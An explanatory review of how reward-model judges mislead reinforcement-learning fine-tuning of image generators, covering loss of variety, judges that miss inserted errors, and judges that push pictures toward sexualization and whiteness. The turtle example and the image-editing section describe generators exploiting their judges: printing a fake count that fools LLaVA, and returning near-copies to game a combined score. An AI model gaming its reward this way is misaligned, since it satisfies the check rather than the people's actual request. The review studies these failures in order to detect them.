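The more recent *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind MJ-Bench) tries to measure the loss of variety. It uses the term preference mode collapse for a generator that converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tone (brightness, contrast and saturation). Most prompts name the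 feature that should vary, such as a receding hairline, the Rococo style or dim light.

Each group of prompts has its own measure. For faces, a recognition network converts each of $N$ faces into a vector $v_i$, and the Identity Divergence Score is the average similarity between all pairs:

$$\text{IDS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

Despite its name, a lower score means more varied faces.

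Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) compares generated pictures with real paintings from the WikiArt collection. A program matches each generated picture to the painting closest in style and counts the different paintings matched. It then estimates how many paintings an unlimited supply of generated pictures would match, and divides that by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 0.18 means that the generator covers about 18% of the stylistic range of real paintings.

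The Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) measures how much layout varies between pictures generated from the same prompt. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in each picture, and SDI is 1 minus the average overlap between boxes from different pictures. The Photographic Variance Score (PVS) is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

Only the layout measure compares pictures generated from the same prompt. The other three mainly show whether the generator can still produce different things when someone asks for them. A low score on these three indicates a more serious fault than similar pictures from one prompt, because the user asked for variety and didn't get it.

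Chen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1 as the judge. They ran both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps and compared them with their own method, D²-Align.

| Training | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | IDS (lower is better) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
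| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest training score and the least variety. It lost three quarters of the base model's coverage of artistic styles and more than half of its range of tone. Faces were nearly identical, and pictures had the usual bright look even when prompts asked for black-and-white or dim lighting. Some held-out scores did not reflect these losses. PickScore went from 0.240 to 0.239, and Q-Align, a VLM-based score for image quality, rose from 4.922 to 4.969. Adding CLIP as a second judge reduced the damage, but Flow-GRPO's style coverage was still only 0.133.

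The size of these losses depends partly on the settings. Chen and colleagues took Flow-GRPO's settings from a stable run that used PickScore, and a KL penalty that works with one judge may be too weak for another. A better-tuned run might have kept more variety.

People also noticed the loss of variety. In a study with 80 sets of pictures, 20 evaluators chose the generator that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For artistic style, they chose the base model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. This is better evidence than most of the automatic scores, although the team that ran the study was also testing its own method.

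D²-Align changes the judge's score instead of adding a penalty. HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the picture into vectors and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that it overrates glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy picture's score. They looked for a more general correction, a vector $b$ that shifts every prompt's vector $e$. With $e_+$ and $e_-$ as the normalized versions of $e + b$ and $e - b$, the corrected prompt vector is

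$$\tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

and they set $\omega$ to 1.5. The procedure first keeps the generator fixed and learns $b$ over 3,000 steps. It then keeps $b$ fixed and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to removing the judge's bias, but the algebra suggests a more specific explanation. Apart from normalization, $\tilde{e}$ equals $e + 2b$, and the first stage chooses the $b$ that gives the base model's own pictures the highest scores. The correction therefore probably rewards pictures for resembling what the base model already makes, somewhat as a KL penalty does. This would explain why the generator stops drifting toward glossy pictures, but not why variety rose above the base model's on all four measures.

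The comparison with the other methods is not entirely fair, because D²-Align and SRPO, an existing method, trained the generator for 20 steps and the others for 300. SRPO beat the base model on three of the four measures of variety without any such correction. The last row of the table is a better test, since it keeps DanceGRPO's settings and changes only the score. With the correction, variety was higher than the base model's on all four measures, though only barely for faces, and the generator regained most of the lost GenEval score. But the correction also cut the gain in HPS-v2.1 from 0.051 to 0.009, so part of the benefit may come from the generator changing less.

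In a separate study of general quality, 20 evaluators compared pictures from five generators on 100 prompts. They chose D²-Align's picture as the best overall 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. Its lead was widest for detail, where they chose it 61.7% of the time, and narrowest for color, where they chose it 29.0% of the time.

### Judges that penalize detail

Oversaturated, glossy pictures come from judges that reward some qualities too much. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) argues that judges built on CLIP or BLIP have the opposite bias and tend to mark a picture down for details the prompt did not mention. Such judges could improve an older generator that often misses parts of the prompt, but push a stronger one toward sparse, plain pictures.

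Their argument treats CLIP's score as a ratio of amounts of information:

$$\text{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\; I(v)}}$$

Here $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v)$ the information in the picture, and $I(v;t)$ the information they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and a picture shows all of them. If the picture contains 9 units, its score is 4/6, or 0.67. A richer picture with 16 units would score 4/8, or 0.50, although it matches the prompt just as well. The formula is a rough analogy, since CLIP does not compute amounts of information, but its prediction that richer pictures score lower can be checked.

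Ba and colleagues tested for this bias by having a language model expand short prompts into more detailed ones, then generating pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The pictures from the detailed prompts had a higher average aesthetic score (6.780 against 6.555), but lower scores from CLIP (0.326 against 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955). Scores from HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed. The bias therefore seems real for CLIP and ImageReward, and small at most for HPSv2 and PickScore.

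Ba and colleagues also built a dataset of 360,000 pictures from expanded prompts and tested whether judges preferred these to the pictures people had chosen for the original prompts. CLIP preferred the new pictures 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. This test is harder to interpret because they counted the new pictures as better based on how they were made, and the pictures came from newer generators. ICT, a judge they trained not to penalize extra detail, preferred the new pictures every time, but this may be partly because it learned to recognize the newer generators' style.

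The evidence that training on these judges leads to sparse pictures is weaker. When Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP, a measure of visual detail based on file compression fell from 313 to 280. But that run had collapsed altogether, and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, so it is little evidence of a milder drift toward plainness. Training on HPSv2 added little detail, and training on ImageReward changed almost nothing. Training on PickScore increased detail but distorted color and style.

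Hong and colleagues got simple, object-centered scenes with Grounding DINO and ORM, in runs that had not collapsed, and these support the claim better. Judges that check only whether a picture matches its prompt may well favor plain pictures, but the claim does not hold for preference models in general. Training with PickScore added detail here, and Clark and colleagues found that training with preference models could produce elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for simple ones.

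Ba and colleagues propose two judges as a remedy. ICT gives a picture the maximum score once it contains everything in the prompt, and HP rates the picture's appeal without using the prompt. Ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained with ICT to the base model in 56% of comparisons, and the one trained with HP in 71%. Most of the improvement people noticed therefore came from HP, and removing the penalty on extra detail, as ICT does, had a smaller effect by itself.

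## Images that contradict the prompt and still score well

A picture can have natural color and no artifacts and still contradict its prompt. If someone asks for a street with no cars and gets an attractive image of a street with a parked car, only a comparison with the prompt reveals the error. Many judges are supposed to make that comparison, and if a judge does it badly, a generator trained on its scores may learn to contradict prompts.

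### The generator's hallucinations and the judge's

In image generation, a hallucination is plausible-looking content that contradicts the prompt or that the prompt rules out. Eight turtles are a hallucination if the prompt asked for six, and so is a parked car if the prompt asked for no cars. A turtle with two heads is an artifact because it doesn't look plausible.

Researchers define hallucination in image generation differently. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) counts every unrequested object and every missing requested object. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) limits the word to unrequested additions, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a rider on "a horse", and treats failures to follow the prompt as a separate problem. *Addressing Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation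 through Factual Image Retrieval* (2024) addresses images that conflict with facts or common sense, such as deep snow on the Golden Gate Bridge because the prompt mentioned winter. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) covers conflicts with the prompt under "faithfulness" and conflicts with world knowledge under "factuality".

The definition based on contradiction suits the study of judges because it usually gives a clear right answer. Every picture must include details that its prompt doesn't specify, so an added detail isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, Kasaei and Rohban identify a real gap in how judges work, since a judge that checks only for the requested items cannot lower a picture's score for anything else in it.

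A VLM used as a judge can also hallucinate, reporting content that the picture lacks. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports two cars in a picture of one. The paper also lists invented objects, wrong colors and made-up relations between objects.

When a judge hallucinates, it can reward an image that contradicts the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and the picture shows eight. If the judge wrongly reports six, it gives the picture a high score instead of the low one it should get, and training then makes that picture more probable. A judge that never counts the turtles may also give a high score, even though it hasn't hallucinated anything. Such mistakes do lasting damage when some feature of the picture reliably triggers them.

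### FOCUS: inserting errors into good pictures

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) measured how often VLM judges overlook errors of this kind. For their benchmark, FOCUS, they inserted known errors into good outputs and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. For the text-to-image part, they took 750 prompts from seven benchmarks, including MJ-Bench, and generated a picture for each with Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction for adding a particular kind of error, and Gemini 3 Pro Image edited the picture accordingly.

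Human annotators compared each edited picture with its original. They kept edits that introduced a subtle but meaningful error and rejected those that were too obvious or had failed. They put edits that left the picture equally good into a separate group. This left 1,844 faulty pictures and 519 harmlessly edited ones. The originals did not have to be perfect, since the test only checks whether the faulty version does worse than the original.

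The errors belong to four categories:

- **Visual fidelity** (510 pictures): a wrong object, number, color, position or size, or something the prompt had forbidden.
- **Scene coherence** (525): for example, photorealistic people in a flat cartoon.
- **Physical plausibility** (477): for example, a shadow that points toward the light.
- **Text rendering** (332): for example, a shop sign that reads "COEFEE".

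Visual fidelity comes closest to hallucination as defined above, so an average over all four categories describes more than hallucinations.

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Each scored pictures one at a time, compared the original with the faulty version, and scored the faulty version with the original as a reference. For the first two methods, Khan and colleagues varied the instructions. The plain version gave the judge only the prompt and the picture or pair of pictures. Others added general grading rules, a list of criteria such as completeness and image quality, or a list of criteria with rules for each. The table shows the percentage of faulty pictures each judge missed.

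| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Single score, rules | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Single score, criteria | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Single score, criteria and rules | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Pairwise, rules | 33.8 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
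| Pairwise, criteria | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Pairwise, criteria and rules | 18.0 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Single score with a reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

With plain single scoring, three of the four judges missed more than half of the errors. Every judge missed fewer with pairwise comparison, and adding criteria brought the miss rate down to between 18% and 26%. Scoring with a reference also helped, but a training run rarely has a correct image to use as the reference.

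"Missed" means something different for each method. In single scoring, a miss means the score did not change. A faulty picture that scored higher than the original counts as a success, so the true failure rate may be higher than the table shows. In pairwise comparison, a miss is any verdict that does not pick the original alone, including ties and wrong choices. With a reference, a miss means the faulty picture received a perfect score.

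Adding criteria and rules to single scoring made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to edits in general, but did not widen the gap between faulty and harmless ones. Its plain score changed for 46.4% of the faulty pictures and 37.3% of the harmless ones. With criteria and rules, the figures rose to 65.7% and 57.5%. The other three judges showed the same pattern. These figures are subtractions from the published table, which does not separate rises in score from falls, so they can't show exactly how well a judge tells the two kinds of edit apart. They do suggest that much of the apparent gain from adding criteria came from scores changing more readily.

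Pairwise judges have a related weakness. When Gemini used criteria to compare an original with a harmlessly edited version, it treated them as equal only 14.2% of the time.

Errors of physical plausibility were the hardest to detect with both single scoring and pairwise comparison, and errors of scene coherence were the easiest. Khan and colleagues suggest that detecting physical errors requires reasoning about physics or common sense, while incoherent scenes are obvious at a glance. When the judges had a reference picture, faulty lettering was particularly hard to detect.

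More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably improve the judges' performance. In single scoring with criteria and rules, the medium reasoning setting gave the best text-to-image results, and in pairwise comparison the highest setting was generally worse than the lower ones. The main results all use the highest setting, so they may somewhat overstate how many errors these judges would miss at a lower setting.

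The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes described an error in its explanation but did not lower the score, especially in single scoring. Khan and colleagues found these cases by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the explanations. Counting them as detections improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed errors did not appear in the explanations either.

FOCUS probably makes judges look worse than they would on ordinary pictures, because the annotators removed the obvious errors. Gemini's lead may also be misleading, since Gemini models made the pictures and devised the errors. But the judges were all large, recent models, and developers often use much smaller ones to train generators.

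FOCUS also has an image-to-text part, which tests judges on written answers about pictures. The judges did better there, missing 32% to 44% of errors with plain single scoring and 12% to 23% with the various forms of pairwise comparison. Because the task is different, these results are weak evidence of how well judges evaluate generated images.

### The generator that wrote the number

In the clearest example of a generator learning to exploit a judge's mistake, Black and colleagues (2023) used DDPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts of the form "*n* animals", with scores based on LLaVA's descriptions of the pictures. The generator learned to write something like the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One example has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

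The score came from BERTScore, which measures how similar two pieces of text are. It represents each word as a vector and, in the version Black and colleagues used, looks for the best match in the description for each word of the prompt:

$$R = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i \in c} \max_{j \in d} \; u_i \cdot w_j$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $d$ is LLaVA's description, and $u_i$ and $w_j$ are the vectors for their words, scaled to length 1. For the prompt "six turtles", any description that mentions turtles matches one of the two words. The rest of the score depends on whether the description contains "six" or a word close to it.

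LLaVA treated the lettering as information about the number of animals. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a known weakness in which writing inside a picture changes what a model recognizes there. BERTScore compared two pieces of text without access to the picture, so it could not correct the count. It also averages only over the words of the prompt, so a description could mention strange lettering without lowering the score much. LLaVA wrongly reported six turtles, and the generator was therefore rewarded for an image of eight when the prompt asked for six.

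The misspelling suggests how the behavior could have started. The lettering only had to be close enough for LLaVA to read it as the number. Once a few pictures happened to contain such lettering and scored better than the rest, reinforcement learning would have made such marks more common.

Black and colleagues noticed the failure by looking at the pictures. They could not have found it from the training score, because the lettering raised that score. An independent count of the animals would have exposed it, but they reported neither such a count nor how often the lettering appeared. For their main examples, they hand-picked the last saved version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. They considered over-optimization an important problem for future work and knew of no general way to prevent it.

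Not every held-out measure would have helped. Another experiment used ImageReward as the training reward for four prompts and tracked scores from the LAION aesthetics predictor. The score for "four wolves in the park" fell within 25,000 queries to the judge, a useful warning that something had gone wrong. But the predictor does not use the prompt, so it cannot check whether an image shows the requested number of wolves.

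The same kind of LLaVA score worked much better when Black and colleagues trained on prompts about animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The pictures came to match the prompts far more closely, even for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model had never drawn successfully. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened either because such scenes are more common as illustrations in the original training data or because LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily. A judge that is good enough for one kind of prompt can therefore fail on another, and a test on activities would not have revealed the problem with counting.

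FOCUS doesn't establish whether newer judges resist this trick. Its lettering errors include misspelled words, missing letters and wrong symbols, and its counting errors change the number of objects, but neither kind involves a caption that states a false count. A developer could easily test for the weakness by printing "six" on a picture of eight turtles and checking whether the score rises. Judges that count the boxes drawn by an object detector should be harder to fool this way, because lettering doesn't add to the count unless the detector mistakes it for an animal.

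### Training on one narrow check

LLaVA was wrong about what it was supposed to measure. A judge can also be accurate but measure too little. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who introduced DiffusionNFT, help separate these two problems. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one signal at a time, using both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. The signals included GenEval, which checks the number, color and position of objects, and an optical character recognition (OCR) score for whether the requested words are legible.

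Their results are easy to misread because the guidance settings vary. Classifier-free guidance is a standard way to make a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde{v} = w\, v(x_t, c) + (1-w)\, v(x_t)$$

When $w$ is above 1, the result exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses guidance and performs very poorly without it. Zheng and colleagues started their single-signal runs from the model without guidance. The table also includes three generators that use guidance, all released by the developers of Flow-GRPO.

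| Generator | Guidance during the test | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Off | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Base model | On | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | Off | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | Off | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.68 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO | On except for OCR | 0.66 | 0.96 | 21.94 | 0.31 |
| OCR, DiffusionNFT | On except for OCR | 0.54 | 0.97 | 21.63 | 0.37 |
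| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | Off | 0.54 | 0.60 | 23.62 | 1.17 |
| PickScore, DiffusionNFT | Off | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.03 | 1.29 |
| GenEval, released Flow-GRPO | On | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| OCR, released Flow-GRPO | On | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, released Flow-GRPO | On | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |

Training on GenEval produced almost perfect scores for composition. It also raised the OCR score, which measures lettering, from 0.12 for the base model without guidance to 0.30 with Flow-GRPO and 0.36 with DiffusionNFT. But both scores are below the 0.59 that the base model gets with guidance, which is how people would normally use it.

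The released generator trained on GenEval used guidance and had an OCR score of 0.66, slightly better than the base model's, so training on composition does not necessarily damage lettering. More likely, the base model relies on guidance to produce legible words, and training on GenEval did not make up for its absence because GenEval does not reward legible words. Training on PickScore did, with OCR scores of 0.60 and 0.64 without guidance.

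The fair reference for the OCR runs is the base model with guidance. Zheng and colleagues found that training only on lettering harmed the generator's other scores, so they turned guidance back on for every measure except OCR. Even with guidance, ImageReward fell from 0.85 to 0.31 with Flow-GRPO and 0.37 with DiffusionNFT, and PickScore also fell. Comparing these rows with the first row of the table would wrongly suggest that training on lettering had greatly improved the pictures.

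The released generator trained on OCR showed no such harm, with an ImageReward score of 0.95. Some of the loss in the other two runs may therefore come from adding guidance to a network trained without it. Black and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023, when they trained only the prediction that uses the prompt and the images deteriorated rapidly after the first round of fine-tuning. They suspected that the guidance strength no longer suited the changed network.

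The released generator trained on PickScore gives the cleanest evidence of a trade-off, because both it and its base model used guidance. Its PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.50, while its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54. People would presumably find many of its pictures more attractive, but more of them had the wrong number, color or position of objects. Prompt fidelity also fell when other teams trained generators on HPS.

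The OCR program and the detector behind GenEval may both have been accurate and still have left most of a picture's qualities unmeasured. Nothing in these results suggests that the program misread the pictures or that the detector miscounted. Zheng and colleagues' combined run supports this. They trained a generator in stages on GenEval, OCR, PickScore, CLIP and HPS-v2.1. Without guidance, it scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on OCR and 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not a training signal. A more accurate OCR program would not have produced those scores. By contrast, adding an aesthetic score to LLaVA's would not have made Black and colleagues' generator draw the requested number of objects.

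These are automatic scores from individual training runs, and several of the judges have faults, so the large differences are more informative than the small ones.

### Tracing the fault to the judge

More recent training runs show similar shortcuts, though it isn't always clear that the judge made a mistake. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinations and noisy scores from judges misguide reinforcement learning. They first trained a text-to-image generator only on a score for following instructions. It behaved as expected on long, detailed prompts, but on short prompts that only named objects, it tended to produce a black shadow of each object. A cat's silhouette is arguably a correct response to "a cat", so the judge seems to have measured too little rather than hallucinated.

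Zhao and colleagues' image-editing run failed because they gave two scores equal weight. Execution measured whether the generator had carried out the instruction, and consistency measured whether it had left the rest of the picture alone. Leaving the picture alone is much easier than editing it well, so the generator began to return near-copies of its input.

An example with invented scores shows why. An unchanged copy gets 1 for consistency and 0 for execution, for an average of 0.5. A rough attempt at the edit might get 0.25 for consistency and 0.5 for execution, which averages only 0.375. Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 makes the two tie at 0.4. Zhao and colleagues tried that weight and found that it helped only slightly. They then switched to

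$$R = \text{execution} \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times \text{consistency})$$

which gives the copy 0 and the rough attempt 0.35. They report that this prevented the shortcut. In the example, both scores were correct throughout, and the only fault was in the formula that combined them.

So neither failure shows that a judge's hallucinations caused a generator's. However, Zhao and colleagues found that VLMs rating an edited picture often missed fine details that they could identify when asked to describe the differences between it and the original. A judge may be able to recognize a contradiction and still fail to penalize it, which fits the explanations in FOCUS that mentioned errors not reflected in the scores.

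To blame a generator's error on its judge, researchers must show that the judge rewards or ignores that error in a controlled test, and that the error becomes more common in the generator's pictures after training. Khan and colleagues provide the first kind of evidence and warn that the errors judges miss could carry over into training, but they did not train a generator. Hong and colleagues tested judges and trained generators on them, but they studied artifacts rather than contradictions of the prompt, and they did not show that training made artifacts more common. Black and colleagues' turtle example most directly connects a specific judge mistake to a specific generator habit, but they did not measure how often either occurred.

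## Sexualized images and changes of race and gender

If the prompt is "a doctor working in a hospital", a picture of a white man in a lab coat is correct, and so is one of a Black woman. A generator that always draws the white man has a fault, but no single picture shows it. Sexualized images can also be missed by a judge that checks only for what the prompt mentions. If the prompt asks for a woman holding a suitcase, such a judge would not lower the score of a picture that shows her holding the suitcase in her underwear.

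Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues studied both problems in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). They first used judges to alter pictures and recorded what changed. They then had the judges score sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown.

### Altering pictures to please a judge

To alter the pictures, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, the method that optimizes the starting noise. It searches for noise $\varepsilon$ that gives a high value of

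$$F(\varepsilon) = \lambda\, r(x_\varepsilon, c) + K(\varepsilon)$$

where $x_\varepsilon$ is the picture that the generator makes from that noise and the prompt $c$, and $r$ is the judge's score. The term $K$ keeps the noise close to what the generator normally receives, and $\lambda$ sets the judge's influence. The search ran for 100 steps per picture, each of which moved the noise slightly in the direction that raises $F$. The generators were SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD, all of which make a picture in one denoising step, and the judges included PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor.

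The study's main limit is that ReNO never changes the generator's weights. The results show in which direction a judge pushes a picture, but not what a generator produces after fine-tuning. They do show that the generator could already make the altered pictures, since each one came from the original weights and some starting noise. The results therefore support two premises of the argument about magnified errors, that the judge's errors are systematic and that the generator can produce the features that trigger them, but they give little evidence of how common those features would become after training.

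A picture might also change because any optimization disturbs it. To control for this, Abdel Magid and colleagues included a score called Incompression, which depends only on how much fine detail a picture has and uses no training data. Their main text describes the score as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in their appendix rewards its absence. They report the results for this control only in charts, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of each change would have happened without a trained judge.

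### Sexualized images

The prompts for this test followed the pattern "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", and none asked for nudity. Each prompt named one of two genders. Some also named one of six racial or ethnic groups, one of 35 everyday situations (such as eating a banana or standing next to a fire hydrant), or both.

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured sexualization in two ways. One was a publicly available classifier that sorts pictures into four levels of not-safe-for-work (NSFW) content: neutral, low, medium and high. They counted a picture as flagged if the classifier considered any level other than neutral the most likely. The other was the share of the visible person that consists of bare skin below the face:

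$$\text{skin} = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

Each $A$ is an area in pixels. For both measures, they subtracted the original picture's value from the optimized picture's value, so bare arms that were already in a beach scene don't count as a change.

PickScore caused the largest increases on both measures. Averaged over the three generators, it raised the share of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The largest rise in flagged pictures, 25 points, came from combining PickScore with PixArt-α DMD. ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor also affected pictures of women more than pictures of men when the generator was SD-Turbo.

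In the sample pictures, people lose clothes and take up sexualized poses as the score rises. The original pictures already matched their prompts, so the optimization was not adding a missing object.

An NSFW classifier can be biased. If it flags a woman's bare shoulders more readily than a man's, the same amount of undressing would produce a larger increase for women. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers may flag certain bodies disproportionately and that ideas of what is inappropriate vary between cultures. The skin measure is a useful check because it is based on areas, and it shows nearly the same imbalance. But it cannot distinguish a swimmer from a sexualized figure, and it relies on a program to separate skin from clothing correctly. Neither measure involved human raters. Together they make it likely that PickScore pushes pictures of women toward less clothing,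 but the exact ratio between women and men is less certain.

The finding also fits the results of MJ-Bench, where PickScore, when it had a preference between two pictures, more often chose the less safe one.

### Race and gender

For race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues needed prompts that specified neither, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They used 15 occupations, including pilot, nurse, housekeeper and politician. Getting enough varied starting pictures was difficult because generators tend to produce a narrow range of people when the prompt doesn't specify who to show.

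The researchers searched for starting noise that would make the neutral prompt produce a person of a chosen race and gender. For each combination of occupation, gender and one of four races, another generator, FLUX.1-dev, first made three reference pictures from a fully specified prompt, such as "photo of an Asian female doctor". The search then adjusted the noise to make the picture resemble the references, using a prompt that named the gender for 200 steps and the neutral prompt for another 200. When the search succeeded, the neutral prompt and the new noise produced an Asian female doctor in this example. It sometimes failed, so some groups had more starting pictures than others.

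A program classified the people in the pictures by race and gender before and after optimization. It used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. CLIP converted each portrait into a vector, and the program averaged the vectors within each of eight groups. It then assigned each generated picture to the group whose average was most similar to the picture's vector.

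With HPS as the judge, 89.2% of the pictures initially classified as non-White became White after optimization. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For pictures of Black people, it was over 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Pictures that started as White almost always stayed White. More than 39% of the women became men under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP.

A test by Abdel Magid and colleagues helps to rule out an explanation that doesn't involve the judges. Each non-White starting picture depended on noise that a long search had found, so any disturbance might have returned the generator to its usual picture, which for many occupations may be a white person. In the test, the procedure lowered the judge's score instead of raising it. This also disturbs the noise, so if the disturbance alone were responsible, it should have made pictures whiter too. Instead,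 the non-White pictures mostly kept their classification, and with HPS and ImageReward some pictures of other groups became Black.

The classifier is a weaker part of the evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe it as a measure of perceived resemblance, because a generated person has no race or gender of their own. They considered classifying skin tone, but found that it depended too much on lighting and ignored features such as hair texture. The classifier also relies on CLIP, and two of the judges are CLIP itself and HPS, a fine-tuned version of it. Some of the measured change could therefore be in features that CLIP associates with white people, such as paler light, and a human viewer might see a smaller change. This objection applies less to ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, and the sample pictures clearly show the person changing. Still, comparing the classifier's results with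 human judgments would make figures such as 89.2% easier to trust.

### How the judges score matched pictures

If judges push pictures toward certain people, they should also score pictures of those people higher when the pictures are otherwise the same. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this on three existing collections of matched pictures. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in different occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and settings.

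They paired each picture with prompts of several kinds. Some named an occupation, and others described a trait, as in "a photo of a trustworthy person" or "a photo of a dishonest person". For each judge, collection and prompt, they then fitted the equation

$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

where $s$ is the judge's score, rescaled so that different judges are comparable. If race and gender had no effect on the score, all the coefficients except $\beta_0$ would be close to zero. They also ranked the pictures in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks for each group.

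HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. They also ranked white men above white women. The order was the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so these two judges seem to give white faces a higher score whatever the prompt. VQAScore instead ranked white people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones, in line with a stereotype. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

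These rankings match the direction of the changes under ReNO, at least for HPS and ImageReward. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that the higher scores could directly explain why people in optimized pictures become white. The two experiments used different pictures and mostly different methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

On average across the judges, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest score gaps between men and women named an occupation. Judges tended to score men higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women higher for jobs held mostly by women. However, judges also scored men higher in a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, while the reverse did not happen.

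A picture of a male nurse matches the prompt "a nurse" just as well as a picture of a female nurse, even though fewer nurses are men. If a judge scores the female nurse higher because she is more typical, the difference in score is an error whenever the developer's true objective includes variety, or even just equal treatment of equally good pictures.

A small error of this kind can have a large effect on a generator, as the exponential formula for the effect of training shows. In an invented example, a base model draws women in 40% of its pictures of doctors, and the judge scores the pictures of men 0.02 higher although they are no better. The distribution that maximizes the training objective then has women in about 20% of the pictures if the KL penalty has a strength of 0.02, and in about 8% if the strength is 0.01. A difference too small to notice in a test could therefore still matter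 in training. Group normalization could make this worse for prompts where the pictures are otherwise very similar.

The matched pictures sometimes differ in more than race and gender, including earrings, facial hair or minor parts of the background. If the programs that made them produced fewer faults in pictures of some groups than others, part of a score gap would reflect real picture quality. The prompts may also be unlike those in the judges' training data.

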